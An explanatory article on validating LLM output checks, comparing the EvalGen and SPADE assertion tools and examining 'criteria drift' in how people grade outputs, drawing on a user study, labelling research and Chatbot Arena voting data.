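SPADE works best for a developer who has revised a prompt many times and already has labelled outputs. The nurse has neither when she starts, which is probably common, since most of the roughly 2,000 runs of SPADE's public demonstration involved a single version of a prompt. EvalGen doesn't need the prompt history because it lets her confirm the criteria, and it collects the labels while she waits. But it picks the best candidate for each criterion separately, as the simple filter did, instead of searching for the best combination. False failures can accumulate less with three or four criteria than with 67 assertions, but they can still add up. For example, if three assertions each fail a different 20% of the good outputs, the set fails 60% of them.

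### The offline comparison

Before their user study, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on two tasks. In the medical task, GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted six kinds of information, such as symptoms and new medications, from records of 84 conversations between doctors and patients. It had to leave out names, ages and anything else that could identify the patient. In the product task, it wrote sales descriptions for 100 Amazon products from their details and customer reviews, and was told not to mention weaknesses. Two of the researchers graded every output and found 68% of the medical outputs and 51% of the product descriptions good.

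SPADE received all of these labels and generated its own criteria. EvalGen received only 16 grades for each task, but the researchers supplied its criteria. The criteria for the medical outputs were length, the presence of all six kinds of information and the absence of personal details. The criteria for the product descriptions were length, Markdown formatting, no links and no negative reviews. An LLM judge checked for personal details and negative reviews, and code checked the rest. The researchers first set the FFR limit at 10%, but SPADE found no acceptable set of checks for the product descriptions until they raised it to 40%. EvalGen used the same limits.

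| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Product: EvalGen | Product: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment score | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

On the product descriptions, EvalGen caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs with four assertions, and SPADE caught about 24 with nine. Some of SPADE's assertions were unrealistic. One looked for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", although a description can be negative without using either. EvalGen instead used an LLM judge to check that the description was positive throughout. On the medical outputs, EvalGen needed fewer assertions but caught no more bad outputs than SPADE. SPADE split the check for the six kinds of information into several assertions and added an unnecessary assertion for a neutral tone.

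Neither system was reliable enough to use unsupervised. On the medical task, both missed 18 of the 27 bad outputs. Personal information was a common fault in these outputs, so either the assertions often missed it or many outputs were bad for reasons outside the criteria. Shankar and colleagues do not report which. On the product task, both systems wrongly rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions, so a company that discarded every rejected description would lose about two in five of the good ones.

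The comparison does not establish that grading works better than prompt histories, because EvalGen differed from SPADE in both where its criteria came from and how it selected assertions, and the experiment did not test these changes separately. The advantage on the product task may have come entirely from the criteria. In the preprint, the researchers take the result as evidence for involving people in choosing criteria. But the people who chose them belonged to the same team that decided which outputs were good, so the criteria were unusually likely to fit the labels. A builder who has read only a handful of outputs would probably choose less well. However, EvalGen did at least as well as SPADE with 16 grades per task, while SPADE had five or six times as many labels.

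In these 2024 results, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the outputs and GPT-4 drafted the assertions. Newer models have since replaced both. A current model would make different mistakes in the outputs and would probably write better checks, so the coverage figures are not a good estimate of what EvalGen would achieve today. The SPADE paper notes that future models might draft the criteria and the code in one step, instead of the two steps SPADE uses.

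### Does it matter which outputs people grade?

Shankar and colleagues tested the sampler on the same two tasks. They compared EvalGen's alternating policy with three others, which picked outputs at random, highest score first, or lowest score first. For each policy they ran ten trials of 16 grades with the same candidate assertions, then measured alignment across the whole dataset.

With random picking, the 16 grades led to a well-aligned set of assertions in some trials and a poor one in others. The three policies based on scores consistently did better. Alternating was not consistently the best of the three, and Shankar and colleagues do not claim to have found the best policy.

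The ten trials are weaker evidence than they may seem. With a fixed set of candidates, a policy based on scores picks the same 16 outputs every time, so its ten trials amount to one result per task. Oddly, grading the outputs most likely to fail and grading those least likely to fail both beat grading a random mixture. With so few separate results, luck may account for part of that. In real use, the scores change as new assertions arrive, and the first one or two outputs a person grades are effectively random. The main argument for alternating is that a builder needs to see both good and bad outputs.

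However, a sample chosen this way is not typical of all the outputs, because it takes those at the top and bottom of the ranking and neglects the middle. The rates on the report card can therefore differ from the rates the builder would find if she graded everything, and she cannot tell whether they are too high or too low.

### What one thumb leaves out

EvalGen collects one grade for each whole output to save the builder's time. If the nurse had three criteria and graded each one separately, 16 outputs would require 48 judgments instead of 16. EvalGen assumes that an output with a thumbs up meets every criterion, so it treats any assertion that fails that output as wrong. A thumbs down means only that something was wrong with the output, and EvalGen credits any assertion that fails it, even for a reason the nurse would reject.

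This can lead EvalGen to choose the worse of two checks. Suppose it must choose between assertion B, the search for the ward's phone number, and assertion C, an LLM judge that looks for "complete safety information". C fails the two outputs without the wound advice, but it also fails two of the outputs that lost a dose, even though their wound advice is fine. C fails no good outputs. Its coverage is 4/6 and its alignment score is 0.80, against 0.50 for B, so EvalGen picks C to check the wound advice.

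A and C together score 0.89, the same as A and B. But the column for wound advice will now show failures where the advice was good, and the nurse may try to fix a part of her prompt that was working. Searching for the best combination, as SPADE does, would not prevent this, because both pairs catch the same outputs. She would have to grade the wound advice separately or read the outputs that C fails. Some participants in the user study asked to grade each criterion separately, and Shankar and colleagues suggest that future tools allow this, still with a thumbs up or down. The reasons builders type for their bad grades could also help, but EvalGen did not use them when it generated candidates.

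Builders could also split a task into components and evaluate each one separately, as Shankar suggested at a reading group in September 2024, according to Latent Space Notes' *Validating The LLM Validators with Shreya* (2024). The nurse could have one prompt extract the medicines and doses and another write the plain-language text. A thumbs down on the extracted list could then only be about medicines or doses. But she would have to maintain two prompts and grade two sets of outputs.

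Another weakness of the report card is that it scores the chosen assertions on the same grades EvalGen used to choose them. If GPT-4 writes five candidates for a criterion, the one that best fits 16 grades will fit them partly by chance, and it will probably do less well on new outputs. The offline comparison mostly avoids this problem because it measured EvalGen's assertions on all 84 or 100 outputs, only 16 of which were used to select them. An ordinary builder doesn't have these extra labels. She can run the assertions on her ungraded outputs and read the results, but she has to look for bad outputs that passed as well as good ones that failed. In the user study, only one of the nine participants used the results table to look for bad outputs that had passed, while the others looked down each column for outputs that had failed.

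Later work has used grades for more than choosing checks. At the same reading group, a practitioner demonstrated a prototype with separate modes for labelling outputs, evaluating them and optimising the prompt, a step that EvalGen leaves to the builder. If such a tool revises prompts to satisfy its own checks, a faulty check does more harm than it does in EvalGen. For example, a prompt revised until it satisfied assertion C might give patients longer and longer safety information, because C would keep failing texts whose wound advice was already fine.

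## What is criteria drift, and what evidence first showed it?

EvalGen treats all of a builder's grades as evidence of a single standard. If the nurse gives the third output a thumbs down and the fourteenth a thumbs up, EvalGen looks for checks that agree with both grades. But her standard may have changed in between. Shankar and colleagues saw this happen when they watched people use the tool. They describe it as a catch-22 because people need criteria to grade outputs, but work out those criteria partly by grading.

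Criteria drift is the researchers' name for a change in a person's criteria, or in how the person interprets them, caused by grading outputs. For example, the nurse thought of her rule about whom to ring for a red wound only after she started reading outputs. A changed grade does not always mean that someone's criteria have drifted. If she gives a thumbs up too quickly, then notices a missing dose and corrects herself, she is applying the same rule more carefully.

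### Nine developers and 100 tweets

Shankar and colleagues recruited participants through a Twitter post addressed to anyone interested in "who validates the validators". They took the first nine respondents who had experience in both coding and building LLM products. The group included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and independent consultants, but no non-expert builders like the nurse.

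The participants' own data might have been confidential, so the researchers supplied a task. GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. The prompt specified a bulleted list with no made-up entities and no hashtags extracted as entities. Participants could change the task or the prompt. Three changed the prompt, one of them to classify the tweets' sentiment instead.

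The sessions took place over Zoom and lasted 45 to 75 minutes. After a demonstration, each participant took control of the researchers' screen and had up to 40 minutes to use EvalGen while thinking aloud. A ten-minute interview followed. The researchers then coded the transcripts and their own notes by labelling individual sentences, grouping the labels into themes for each participant, and combining the themes across all nine participants.

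Participants generally began by skimming the table of 100 outputs. Six then asked EvalGen to suggest criteria, and a seventh wrote one criterion before doing the same. The other two, P4 and P9, graded five to ten outputs first. After seeing the suggestions, participants deleted some and added one or two criteria of their own. Some then graded ten more outputs and stopped, while others kept grading for up to ten minutes. Three repeated the process, and more than half said they would have liked to, given more time.

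### New criteria and new readings of old ones

One kind of drift is adding a criterion. Five participants (P2, P5, P6, P8 and P9) wanted to do this when they saw a new type of bad output. This was awkward in EvalGen because they could not return to the criteria screen. They had to wait for every candidate assertion to finish running, go past the report card and start again.

Participants wanted new criteria even though eight of the nine had been pleasantly surprised by EvalGen's suggestions. P7 found that the seven suggestions covered everything they wanted. But P9, who graded outputs first, noticed some rules during grading that the prompt did not include. P2, who had not graded first, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more outputs before choosing criteria.

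The other kind of drift is reinterpreting a criterion already on the list, and Shankar and colleagues report it for the same five people. P2 and P8 each had a "proper noun" criterion, which required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, such as "Nike". At first they gave a thumbs down to any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns, so an output with two proper nouns out of three entities would pass.

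P2 and P8 may have realised that their first rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 could do. It is hard to tell which. The nurse could at least consider whether a patient would be harmed, but nobody was going to use the extracted entities, so P2 and P8 had no purpose against which to judge the new rule.

All the participants had a criterion against entities with hashtags, but they interpreted it differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", P5 did not want Nike extracted at all, whereas P9 wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same line of code, which searched the output for a hash sign. That check matched P9's grades but not P5's.

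Shankar and colleagues suggest that P5's case can count as drift, because P5 could refine the criterion only after grading several outputs. A disagreement between two people is not enough to show drift, since each could have held their view from the start. P7 also began to reconsider the hashtag rule after noticing that the model sometimes kept the hash sign and sometimes dropped it. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," P7 said. P7 is not among the five participants listed for either kind of drift, so the researchers may have counted conservatively.

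P8 twice gave a thumbs down to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. EvalGen was therefore choosing checks to fit a standard P8 no longer held, even though consistency is normally desirable in someone who labels data. The researchers knew the reason for these two grades only because P8 was thinking aloud. From the grades alone, P8's standard would have looked steady, so a count of changed grades would underestimate how often criteria drift.

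### Mixed ratings and uneven trust

At the end, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" on a scale where 7 was the strongest agreement. From P1 to P9, the ratings were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5. Four ratings were above the midpoint, four were below it and one was on it.

In the preprint, but not the published paper, Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. While grading, P2, P5, P7, P8 and P9 said things like "I guess" in a questioning tone. But those five gave an average rating of 3.6 and the other four gave 4.0, a negligible difference in so small a group. The five participants whose criteria drifted averaged 4.0, slightly more than the rest. Misread criteria probably account for some of the dissatisfaction. P7, who gave the rating of 1, was one of four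 participants puzzled by how little their grades counted.

Participants found the code assertions more obviously wrong than the LLM judges, yet they found the judges harder to trust, mainly because code was easier to edit. Three wanted to see the candidate functions and pick the best one themselves. P7 would read a function of ten lines or less, but would probably judge a longer one by its results. P3, P6 and P8 doubted that LLM judges were reliable enough to check outputs in a live product, although P8 sometimes preferred them to code because they handled unexpected formats better. P3 also wanted a separate limit on false failures for each criterion, since a few mistakes are acceptable on some criteria, while others "must absolutely pass".

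Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that the wish to inspect code may be specific to expert programmers. The nurse could not find the fault in a Python function, but she could read a judge's prompt and correct a sentence in it. Unlike the nine programmers in the study, she might therefore trust assertions written as prompts more than those written as code. The study can't show whether non-programmers would do so, because it included none.

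### How a change of mind moves the score

Drift also affects the numbers on the report card. The nurse originally graded 10 outputs as good and 6 as bad. Assertions A (missing doses) and B (the ward's phone number) together failed all six bad outputs and two of the good ones, for an alignment score of 0.89.

She now rereads the four outputs that left out a dose. In two of them, the only missing dose was for a skin cream. The notes gave the amount in grams, but the output said "a thin layer". She decides this is better advice, because patients do not weigh cream at home. She relaxes her rule to cover only medicines that people swallow or inject, and regrades those two outputs as good.

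She now has 12 good outputs and 4 bad ones. A and B still fail all the bad ones, so coverage stays at 1.00. But they now fail four good outputs, the two from before and the two she has just regraded, so the false failure rate rises from 0.20 to 0.33 (4/12). The alignment score falls to 0.80, even though the outputs and assertions have not changed.

The scores of the individual assertions also change. A falls from 0.73 to 0.57, as expected. B rises from 0.50 to 0.67, although the nurse has not reconsidered anything that B checks, because the two bad outputs that B catches are now half of the four bad outputs instead of a third of six.

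Other changes of mind would have different effects. Suppose that, instead of relaxing the dose rule, she notices that two outputs she graded good contain abbreviations patients will not understand. Both assertions passed these outputs. She adds a criterion and regrades them as bad, which lowers coverage because neither assertion checks for abbreviations. Or suppose she decides that doses must appear in figures, and regrades as bad the two outputs that give them in words. Assertion A already failed those two, so the score becomes perfect. Each row below starts from her original grades.

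| Change in the nurse's criteria | Good | Bad | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Relaxes the dose rule | 12 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Adds a rule about abbreviations | 8 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Requires doses in figures | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A higher score can therefore mean that the checks have improved or that the builder has started to agree with them. If the nurse kept her old grades for consistency, as P8 did, the score would stay at 0.89 but would reflect a standard she no longer held.

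Drift can also change which assertions EvalGen selects. In the user study, EvalGen chose the assertion with the highest coverage among those with a false failure rate of at most 20%. A's rate is exactly 20% on the nurse's original grades but well above that after she relaxes the dose rule, so EvalGen would reject A if she ran the selection again. She would then have no check on doses unless another candidate met the limit.

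### Is it impossible to settle criteria in advance?

Shankar and colleagues conclude from their sessions that nobody can completely determine the criteria before a person has judged some outputs. Their abstract also makes a milder claim, that some criteria appear to depend on the particular outputs people see. The sessions support the milder claim well. P2 and P8 applied one version of their rule and then wanted another, so careless grading cannot explain the change. The researchers also had no obvious interest in finding drift, since it exposed a weakness in their own interface.

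The strong claim depends partly on the word "completely". Nobody can list every way a text might go wrong, and a single unforeseen failure makes any list incomplete. Some criteria can still be set before seeing outputs. If the nurse's text has to fit into a 160-character phone message, no output will change that limit. Without such a constraint, even a length criterion is harder to set in advance. P3 said they would look at a histogram of word counts for a batch of outputs to see whether the unusually long or short ones had other faults. A builder mainly needs to know how many of her criteria are likely to change, and whether the changes would lead her to choose a different prompt or model. The study did not examine either question.

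Nine people are also too few to show how common drift is. Even if they had been a random sample of developers, five out of nine would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%. But they had all volunteered because the problem interested them. All but one worked on the same kind of task, which was new to them and in which they had no stake. A nurse who has explained discharge instructions to patients for years has probably thought harder about what makes them good, and might change her criteria less. But the outputs she would judge are longer than a list of three entities and can go wrong in more ways, which could lead her to change them more.

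Most participants also started with criteria that GPT-4 had written. Some of those who reinterpreted or replaced a criterion may have been correcting the list to match a view they already held, rather than changing their minds.

The study had no comparison group. Everyone graded outputs while talking about the task for up to 40 minutes, and the talking itself might have led them to revise their criteria. Participants had generally skimmed the table of outputs before they chose any criteria, so the study did not test how well people can write criteria without seeing outputs. The finding that people kept refining their criteria even if they graded first rests on two participants, P4 and P9, and only P9 is among the five listed for drift. A better test would have some people grade outputs while others discussed the task for the same time without seeing any, then compare how much each group changed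 its criteria.

Shankar and colleagues observed drift but did not measure it. They do not report how many criteria or grades each person changed. A measurement would have to allow for ordinary inconsistency, which *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) found can be large. In that study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in their areas of expertise over two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Zhang and colleagues included one identical idea in both rounds without telling the participants.

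The average rating of that idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings were much less stable, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change of opinion. The importance that participants gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed about the same.

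People's ratings can therefore change a good deal while their criteria hardly change. P2 wanted to replace "all" with "most", which is stronger evidence of drift than if P2 had only graded the same output bad at the start and good at the end.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also supports the milder claim. Its participants, who included subject experts and lay users, refined their criteria and added new ones after reviewing outputs. But the paper questions how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. Some topics became less prominent in people's criteria as new ones appeared, perhaps because concrete examples had narrowed their attention. If the nurse started with rambling outputs, she might add a rule about brevity and forget about tone. She would have to grade a different batch to learn whether the new rule mattered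 to her in general.

### Other uses of the term

Researchers still use "criteria drift" in its original sense. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents Attune, a tool for steering automatic scoring, applies the term to users who discover and revise criteria by working with outputs. Some practitioners use it more loosely. In his talk *Your Evals Are Meaningless (And Here's How to Fix Them)*, Sharma (2025), a co-founder of the evaluation company HoneyHive, used it for any gap between an evaluator's idea of a good output and the user's, including a gap caused by a change in the model behind an LLM judge. The written version of the talk notes that EvalGen's makers had described something more specific.

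*The Eval Automation Trap* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, uses the term for a rubric that has gone out of date. A team writes the rubric to suit one model's outputs, then keeps using it after the model changes and produces outputs of a different kind. This can happen without any change in the people or the judge. Shankar and colleagues write in the preprint that any change to the prompt or the model can cause criteria drift, which may have encouraged this usage. In their account, however, the new outputs lead a person to rethink the criteria.

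A change in the judge's verdicts is better called judge drift. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that changing the evaluator can change a score even when the outputs stay the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) reproduces the problem by replacing the judge's model or giving the judge a stricter scoring prompt.

On a report card, judge drift can look much like criteria drift. Suppose the nurse's grades stay the same, but a company updates the model that assertion A uses. A then fails two more good outputs. Coverage stays at 1.00, the false failure rate rises to 0.40 and the alignment score falls to 0.75. She had to rewrite A when she relaxed her dose rule, but here her opinion hasn't changed, so she needs to restore the old judge or correct the new one. If she has kept the 16 outputs, her grades and A's earlier verdicts, she can tell the two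 cases apart by rerunning A on those outputs, a few times in case its verdicts vary by chance, and regrading them without looking at her old grades.

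## Why do criteria change while people grade?

When the nurse decided that "a thin layer" was better advice than a number of grams, she relaxed a rule and changed two grades. Her report card would look the same whatever her reason, but she should keep the new version if she had found a fault in her rule and go back to the old one if she was tired and wanted to finish.

Her change of mind has at least four possible explanations. One is discovery, which would mean the output reminded her of a standard she already held, since she has told patients for years to use a thin layer but never wrote it down as a rule. Another is construction, which would mean she had no view about creams until she had to grade an output about one, and formed her view on the spot. In that case, if the first cream had been a strong steroid, where the amount matters more, she might have made the opposite rule.

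It could also be adaptation. The model kept leaving out the grams, and she came to accept that as normal for this kind of text. With a better model she would have stayed strict. Or it could be inconsistency, where her standard stays the same but she applies it unevenly, because she is tired or because the previous output was so bad that this one looked fine.

Several of these can happen in one session. Shankar and colleagues' remarks in the EvalGen study fit three of them. They attribute some mismatches between checks and grades to criteria that participants had not put into words, which suggests discovery. They also write that participants reinterpreted criteria to fit the model's behaviour, which is adaptation. And they found the grading inconsistent enough that they suggested majority voting among several graders. Three participants had trouble keeping all their criteria in mind at once,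 which would produce uneven grades even if the criteria never changed.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

In blind regrading, a person grades some outputs again without seeing the earlier grades or knowing which outputs are repeats. Repeats a few minutes apart measure ordinary inconsistency, and repeats after a week or more can show lasting change. A test of order gives the same outputs to several groups of people in different sequences. Researchers could also wait until people's criteria have stopped changing and then bring in fresh outputs from another model. The four explanations predict different results:

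| | Blind regrading | Same outputs, different order | Fresh outputs from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Old grades move to the new rule and stay there | Groups end with much the same criteria | New faults add criteria, and old criteria stand |
| Construction | Old grades move to the new rule and stay there if the person remembers it | Groups end with different criteria | People settle new questions on the spot, in different ways |
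| Adaptation | Grades get harsher after better outputs and milder after worse ones | Groups differ while their recent outputs differ in quality | Old criteria become stricter or looser |
| Inconsistency | Grades change in both directions about equally | Errors gather late in the session, whichever outputs come last | No lasting change |

Discovery and construction are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both can leave a person with a firm new rule. Telling them apart requires comparing groups who started out alike and saw the outputs in different orders. Adaptation can also look like a brief order effect, but an adapted standard should last, while the effect of one bad output should fade after the next few.

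Shankar and colleagues ran none of these tests. EvalGen chose which outputs came next, participants could revisit their earlier grades, and the outputs supplied for the task all came from one model. Researchers have run versions of blind regrading on other material. For example, Zhang and colleagues hid the same research idea in two rounds of ratings. The closest thing to a test with other models comes from a public voting site.

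### Concept evolution

People had a similar problem when they labelled examples to train older machine-learning systems. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in a labeller's idea of a category, such as spam or travel-related web pages. Labellers decide whether an item belongs to a category and graders decide whether it is good, but both apply a standard they have only partly spelled out.

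In the talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) described a test of how common this is. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages in two sessions four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so the labels on about 37 pages changed. For six of the nine, the change was statistically significant on a test of symmetry.

A test of symmetry compares the number of changes in each direction. Suppose a person labels pages "yes" or "no" and later changes 37 labels. If the person is merely inconsistent, about as many pages should go from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes", say 19 and 18. If 25 went from "yes" to "no" and only 12 went the other way, the split would be unlikely by chance and would suggest that the person's category had become narrower. By this test, random inconsistency is a poor explanation for six of these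 nine experts. But the test can't show whether they had discovered, constructed or adapted a standard, or had forgotten in four weeks how they had treated borderline pages.

The direction of the label changes showed much more than their number alone would have. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency is Key* that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language-processing tasks. The experts were fairly steady by that measure. If the nurse regrades 16 outputs and changes four, that is not unusual for someone whose criteria have stayed the same.

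Kulesza and colleagues also tested a remedy. In ordinary labelling, each item goes into one of two piles, such as "cat" and "not cat". Their structured labelling tool let people make named groups within each pile, such as "lions" or "cat posters", and move, merge or split the groups later. An assisted version recommended groups and showed similar items. Amershi reports that people revised their labels significantly more with these tools than with ordinary labelling, and labelled more consistently.

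This combination suggests that many of the revisions were deliberate. A person who decides that lions don't count as cats can move all the lions at once, including those already sorted. The combination also shows that consistency is weak evidence of discovery, because someone could apply an arbitrary decision about lions just as consistently.

Later descriptions of concept evolution also leave its cause open. *Machine Teaching* (2017) says that a person's notion of a category "is defined and refined over time", which could mean that the person constructs it or discovers it. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant*, which describes a tool for sorting large document collections, notes that analysts start with a loose idea of their categories and develop it as they learn what the collection contains. They are learning partly about the documents, not about their own preferences. Similarly, the nurse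 may always have wanted texts that patients cannot misread, and may learn from the outputs only which misreadings to guard against.

Teachers' rubrics change for a similar reason. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to a finding from a 2017 paper by Singh and colleagues on Gradescope, a system for grading handwritten work. They report that instructors often update their rubrics to reflect common errors as they grade more assignments. When a physics teacher adds a line about a sign error that half the class has made, her idea of a correct answer has probably not changed, and discovery is the natural explanation. It is less certain how she decides how many marks to deduct. She may have no prior view, or she may be lenient because so many pupils made the error, so one new line can involve discovery, construction and adaptation.

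Unlike the nurse, a teacher has a fixed number of exams, so she can regrade them all under the final rubric before anyone sees a mark. The nurse's assistant will keep producing outputs after she has settled on her checks.

### Preferences that people make as they answer

The idea of construction comes from psychological research on choice. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small win, and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had known what each bet was worth to them, they should have ranked the bets the same way both times. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often form their preferences while answering, so the form of the question affects the answer.

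If this applies to the nurse, her standard may depend on how a tool presents the outputs. EvalGen shows one output at a time, and a missing dose is a clear reason for a thumbs down. If she saw two texts side by side, she might notice that one is much kinder and give tone more weight. Researchers could test for construction by having one group grade outputs singly and another compare the same outputs in pairs, then checking whether the groups write different rubrics.

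A nurse's judgment of discharge instructions is quite different from a choice between unfamiliar bets. She knows what happens to patients who misunderstand a dose, and no arrangement of outputs is likely to persuade her that doses don't matter. It is more plausible that she constructs her preferences while grading when she faces a question she has never had to answer, such as how much reassurance a text should contain. The EvalGen participants had an unfamiliar task and faced many questions like that, so construction might explain more of their drift than of hers.

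### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The largest relevant set of human judgments comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site hides the models' names until after the vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these votes to examine whether people had become harsher judges of models that had not changed.

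Chen and colleagues used a public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only votes comparing two "frozen" models. A model counted as frozen if its maker sold it as a fixed, dated version or had published a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. They then looked for changes over time within each pair, so the arrival of better or worse models on the site could not by itself produce a trend.

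Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. This trend combines many overlapping pairs, since 92% of the votes came in 2024 and half were on pairs that people had judged for about two months or less. But Chen and colleagues also picked out fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period. The share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

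Meanwhile, people's choices between the two answers changed much less. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes, so the finding of a stable ranking applies mainly to 2024. Adaptation would produce this pattern. People can pick the better of two answers by comparing them, but to call both bad, they need an idea of what is good enough. According to the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, that idea depends on everything of the kind a person has experienced, so the same answer should look worse as AI improves.

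Data from the whole site fit this account. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all contests was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

### Other explanations for the harsher votes

People may have started asking harder questions, but that seems to explain only part of the trend. The log does not contain the prompts, though it records their language and length, whether they involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags. Adjusting for the prompt's content, its length and whether the conversation went beyond one turn reduced the trend slightly, from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. For easy English prompts without follow-up questions, the trend was 1.30 points a month.

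A frozen model can also behave differently if a company changes its standing instructions or limits the length of its answers. Chen and colleagues used answer length to look for such changes. Only eight of the 40 models they checked passed a strict stability test, but the trend between pairs of those eight was still 1.16 points a month. The trend also persisted within the periods between changes to the voting page, where it was 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on which changes they counted.

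Individual voters became harsher over time, so it seems unlikely that the change came only from enthusiasts giving way to sceptics. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the same voter's chance of voting "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair repeatedly, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though there were far fewer of these votes. Newcomers also became harsher. Their first recorded votes were 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they arrived. The log identifies voters by a code based on their network address, so some of them may be several people who share a connection.

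Chen and colleagues also examined the eighteen frozen models with the most data. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for seventeen of them, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 percentage points a month. For each model, they then measured the monthly rise on frozen pairs that did not include it and subtracted that from the model's own rise. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of one model's contests in January and 22% in June. If the share on other pairs rose by 6 points over the same months, only 1 of the 7 points is particular to that model's contests. After this correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

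The correction shows that the change was common to nearly all the models. Either a shift in the voters' standards or harder prompts could have caused this, since both would affect every model at once. Comparing votes by the same person cannot separate the two causes either, because each vote concerns a new prompt and people may try harder questions as they gain experience. The adjustments for prompts make it less likely that harder prompts explain the whole rise, but only votes on identical, saved answers could rule that out.

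If the voters did change, they may have started wanting better answers, or they may have read more closely and noticed more faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a vote of "both are bad" is consistent with either. Wanting better answers is adaptation, but noticing more faults looks more like learning to apply a standard that stayed the same. The researchers suggest giving people answers with known flaws. If voters find more of the flaws over time, they are reading more closely, and if they find the same flaws but reject more answers, their threshold has risen.

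Chatbot Arena also provided a test of short-term effects, because the site chose which models each voter saw. If strong answers immediately made people judge weaker ones more harshly, "both are bad" votes should have been more common just after a voter saw a strong model. Instead, when the better model in the previous contest was rated 100 points higher, the probability of a "both are bad" vote on the next frozen pair was 0.11 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits a standard that changes slowly, but it is only limited evidence about a builder's session, where a person may read dozens of outputs from the same model on the same task.

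### A voting public and one builder

The Arena study is evidence that adaptation can happen, but it did not measure criteria drift. Its trend is an average over hundreds of thousands of voters and fifteen months. At 1.71 percentage points a month, the expected change during a 40-minute EvalGen session would be less than two thousandths of a point, so general improvement in AI during the session cannot explain why anyone's criteria changed.

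The changes also went in different directions. Arena voters became harsher, while two EvalGen participants wanted to relax a rule after seeing the model's outputs. Adaptation could explain both, since seeing better models should raise people's standards and seeing repeated faults should lower them. But because adaptation could explain a change in either direction, testing it requires a prediction made in advance. Researchers could assign some builders a strong model and others a weak one, then have all of them grade the same middling outputs. If standards adapt, the builders who used the strong model should grade more harshly.

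An average can also hide individual drift. If half the builders on a platform became stricter about brevity and the other half became more relaxed, the overall pass rate might stay level even though everyone had changed. A small shift in the average is also weak evidence about any one person, whose ordinary inconsistency may be much larger. Arena's log could not show the nurse's kind of drift anyway, because a vote records whether an answer was acceptable but not which criterion it broke. The log does not record whether voters could program or knew the subject they were asking about.

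### Do criteria ever settle?

Shankar and colleagues think their participants' criteria would have kept changing even after another hour or two of grading, because participants adjusted them to suit the outputs they saw, and new outputs could always prompt further changes. They compare this to the law, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier rulings left open.

One of Shankar and colleagues' participants said that people know a bad output when they see it. The remark echoes Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who declined to define the kind of material at issue in a 1964 obscenity case and wrote, "I know it when I see it." The law scholar Paul Gewirtz defended this way of judging in a 1996 article. In Shankar and colleagues' account, he argued that a subjective judgment is not necessarily irrational and that there are good reasons to accept imperfection in judges.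 Gewirtz wanted judges to be able to say of a ruling that "it's a start, and I'll keep thinking". Shankar and colleagues also question whether there is any true set of grades for a tool to collect, and whether the work of validating the checks ever ends.

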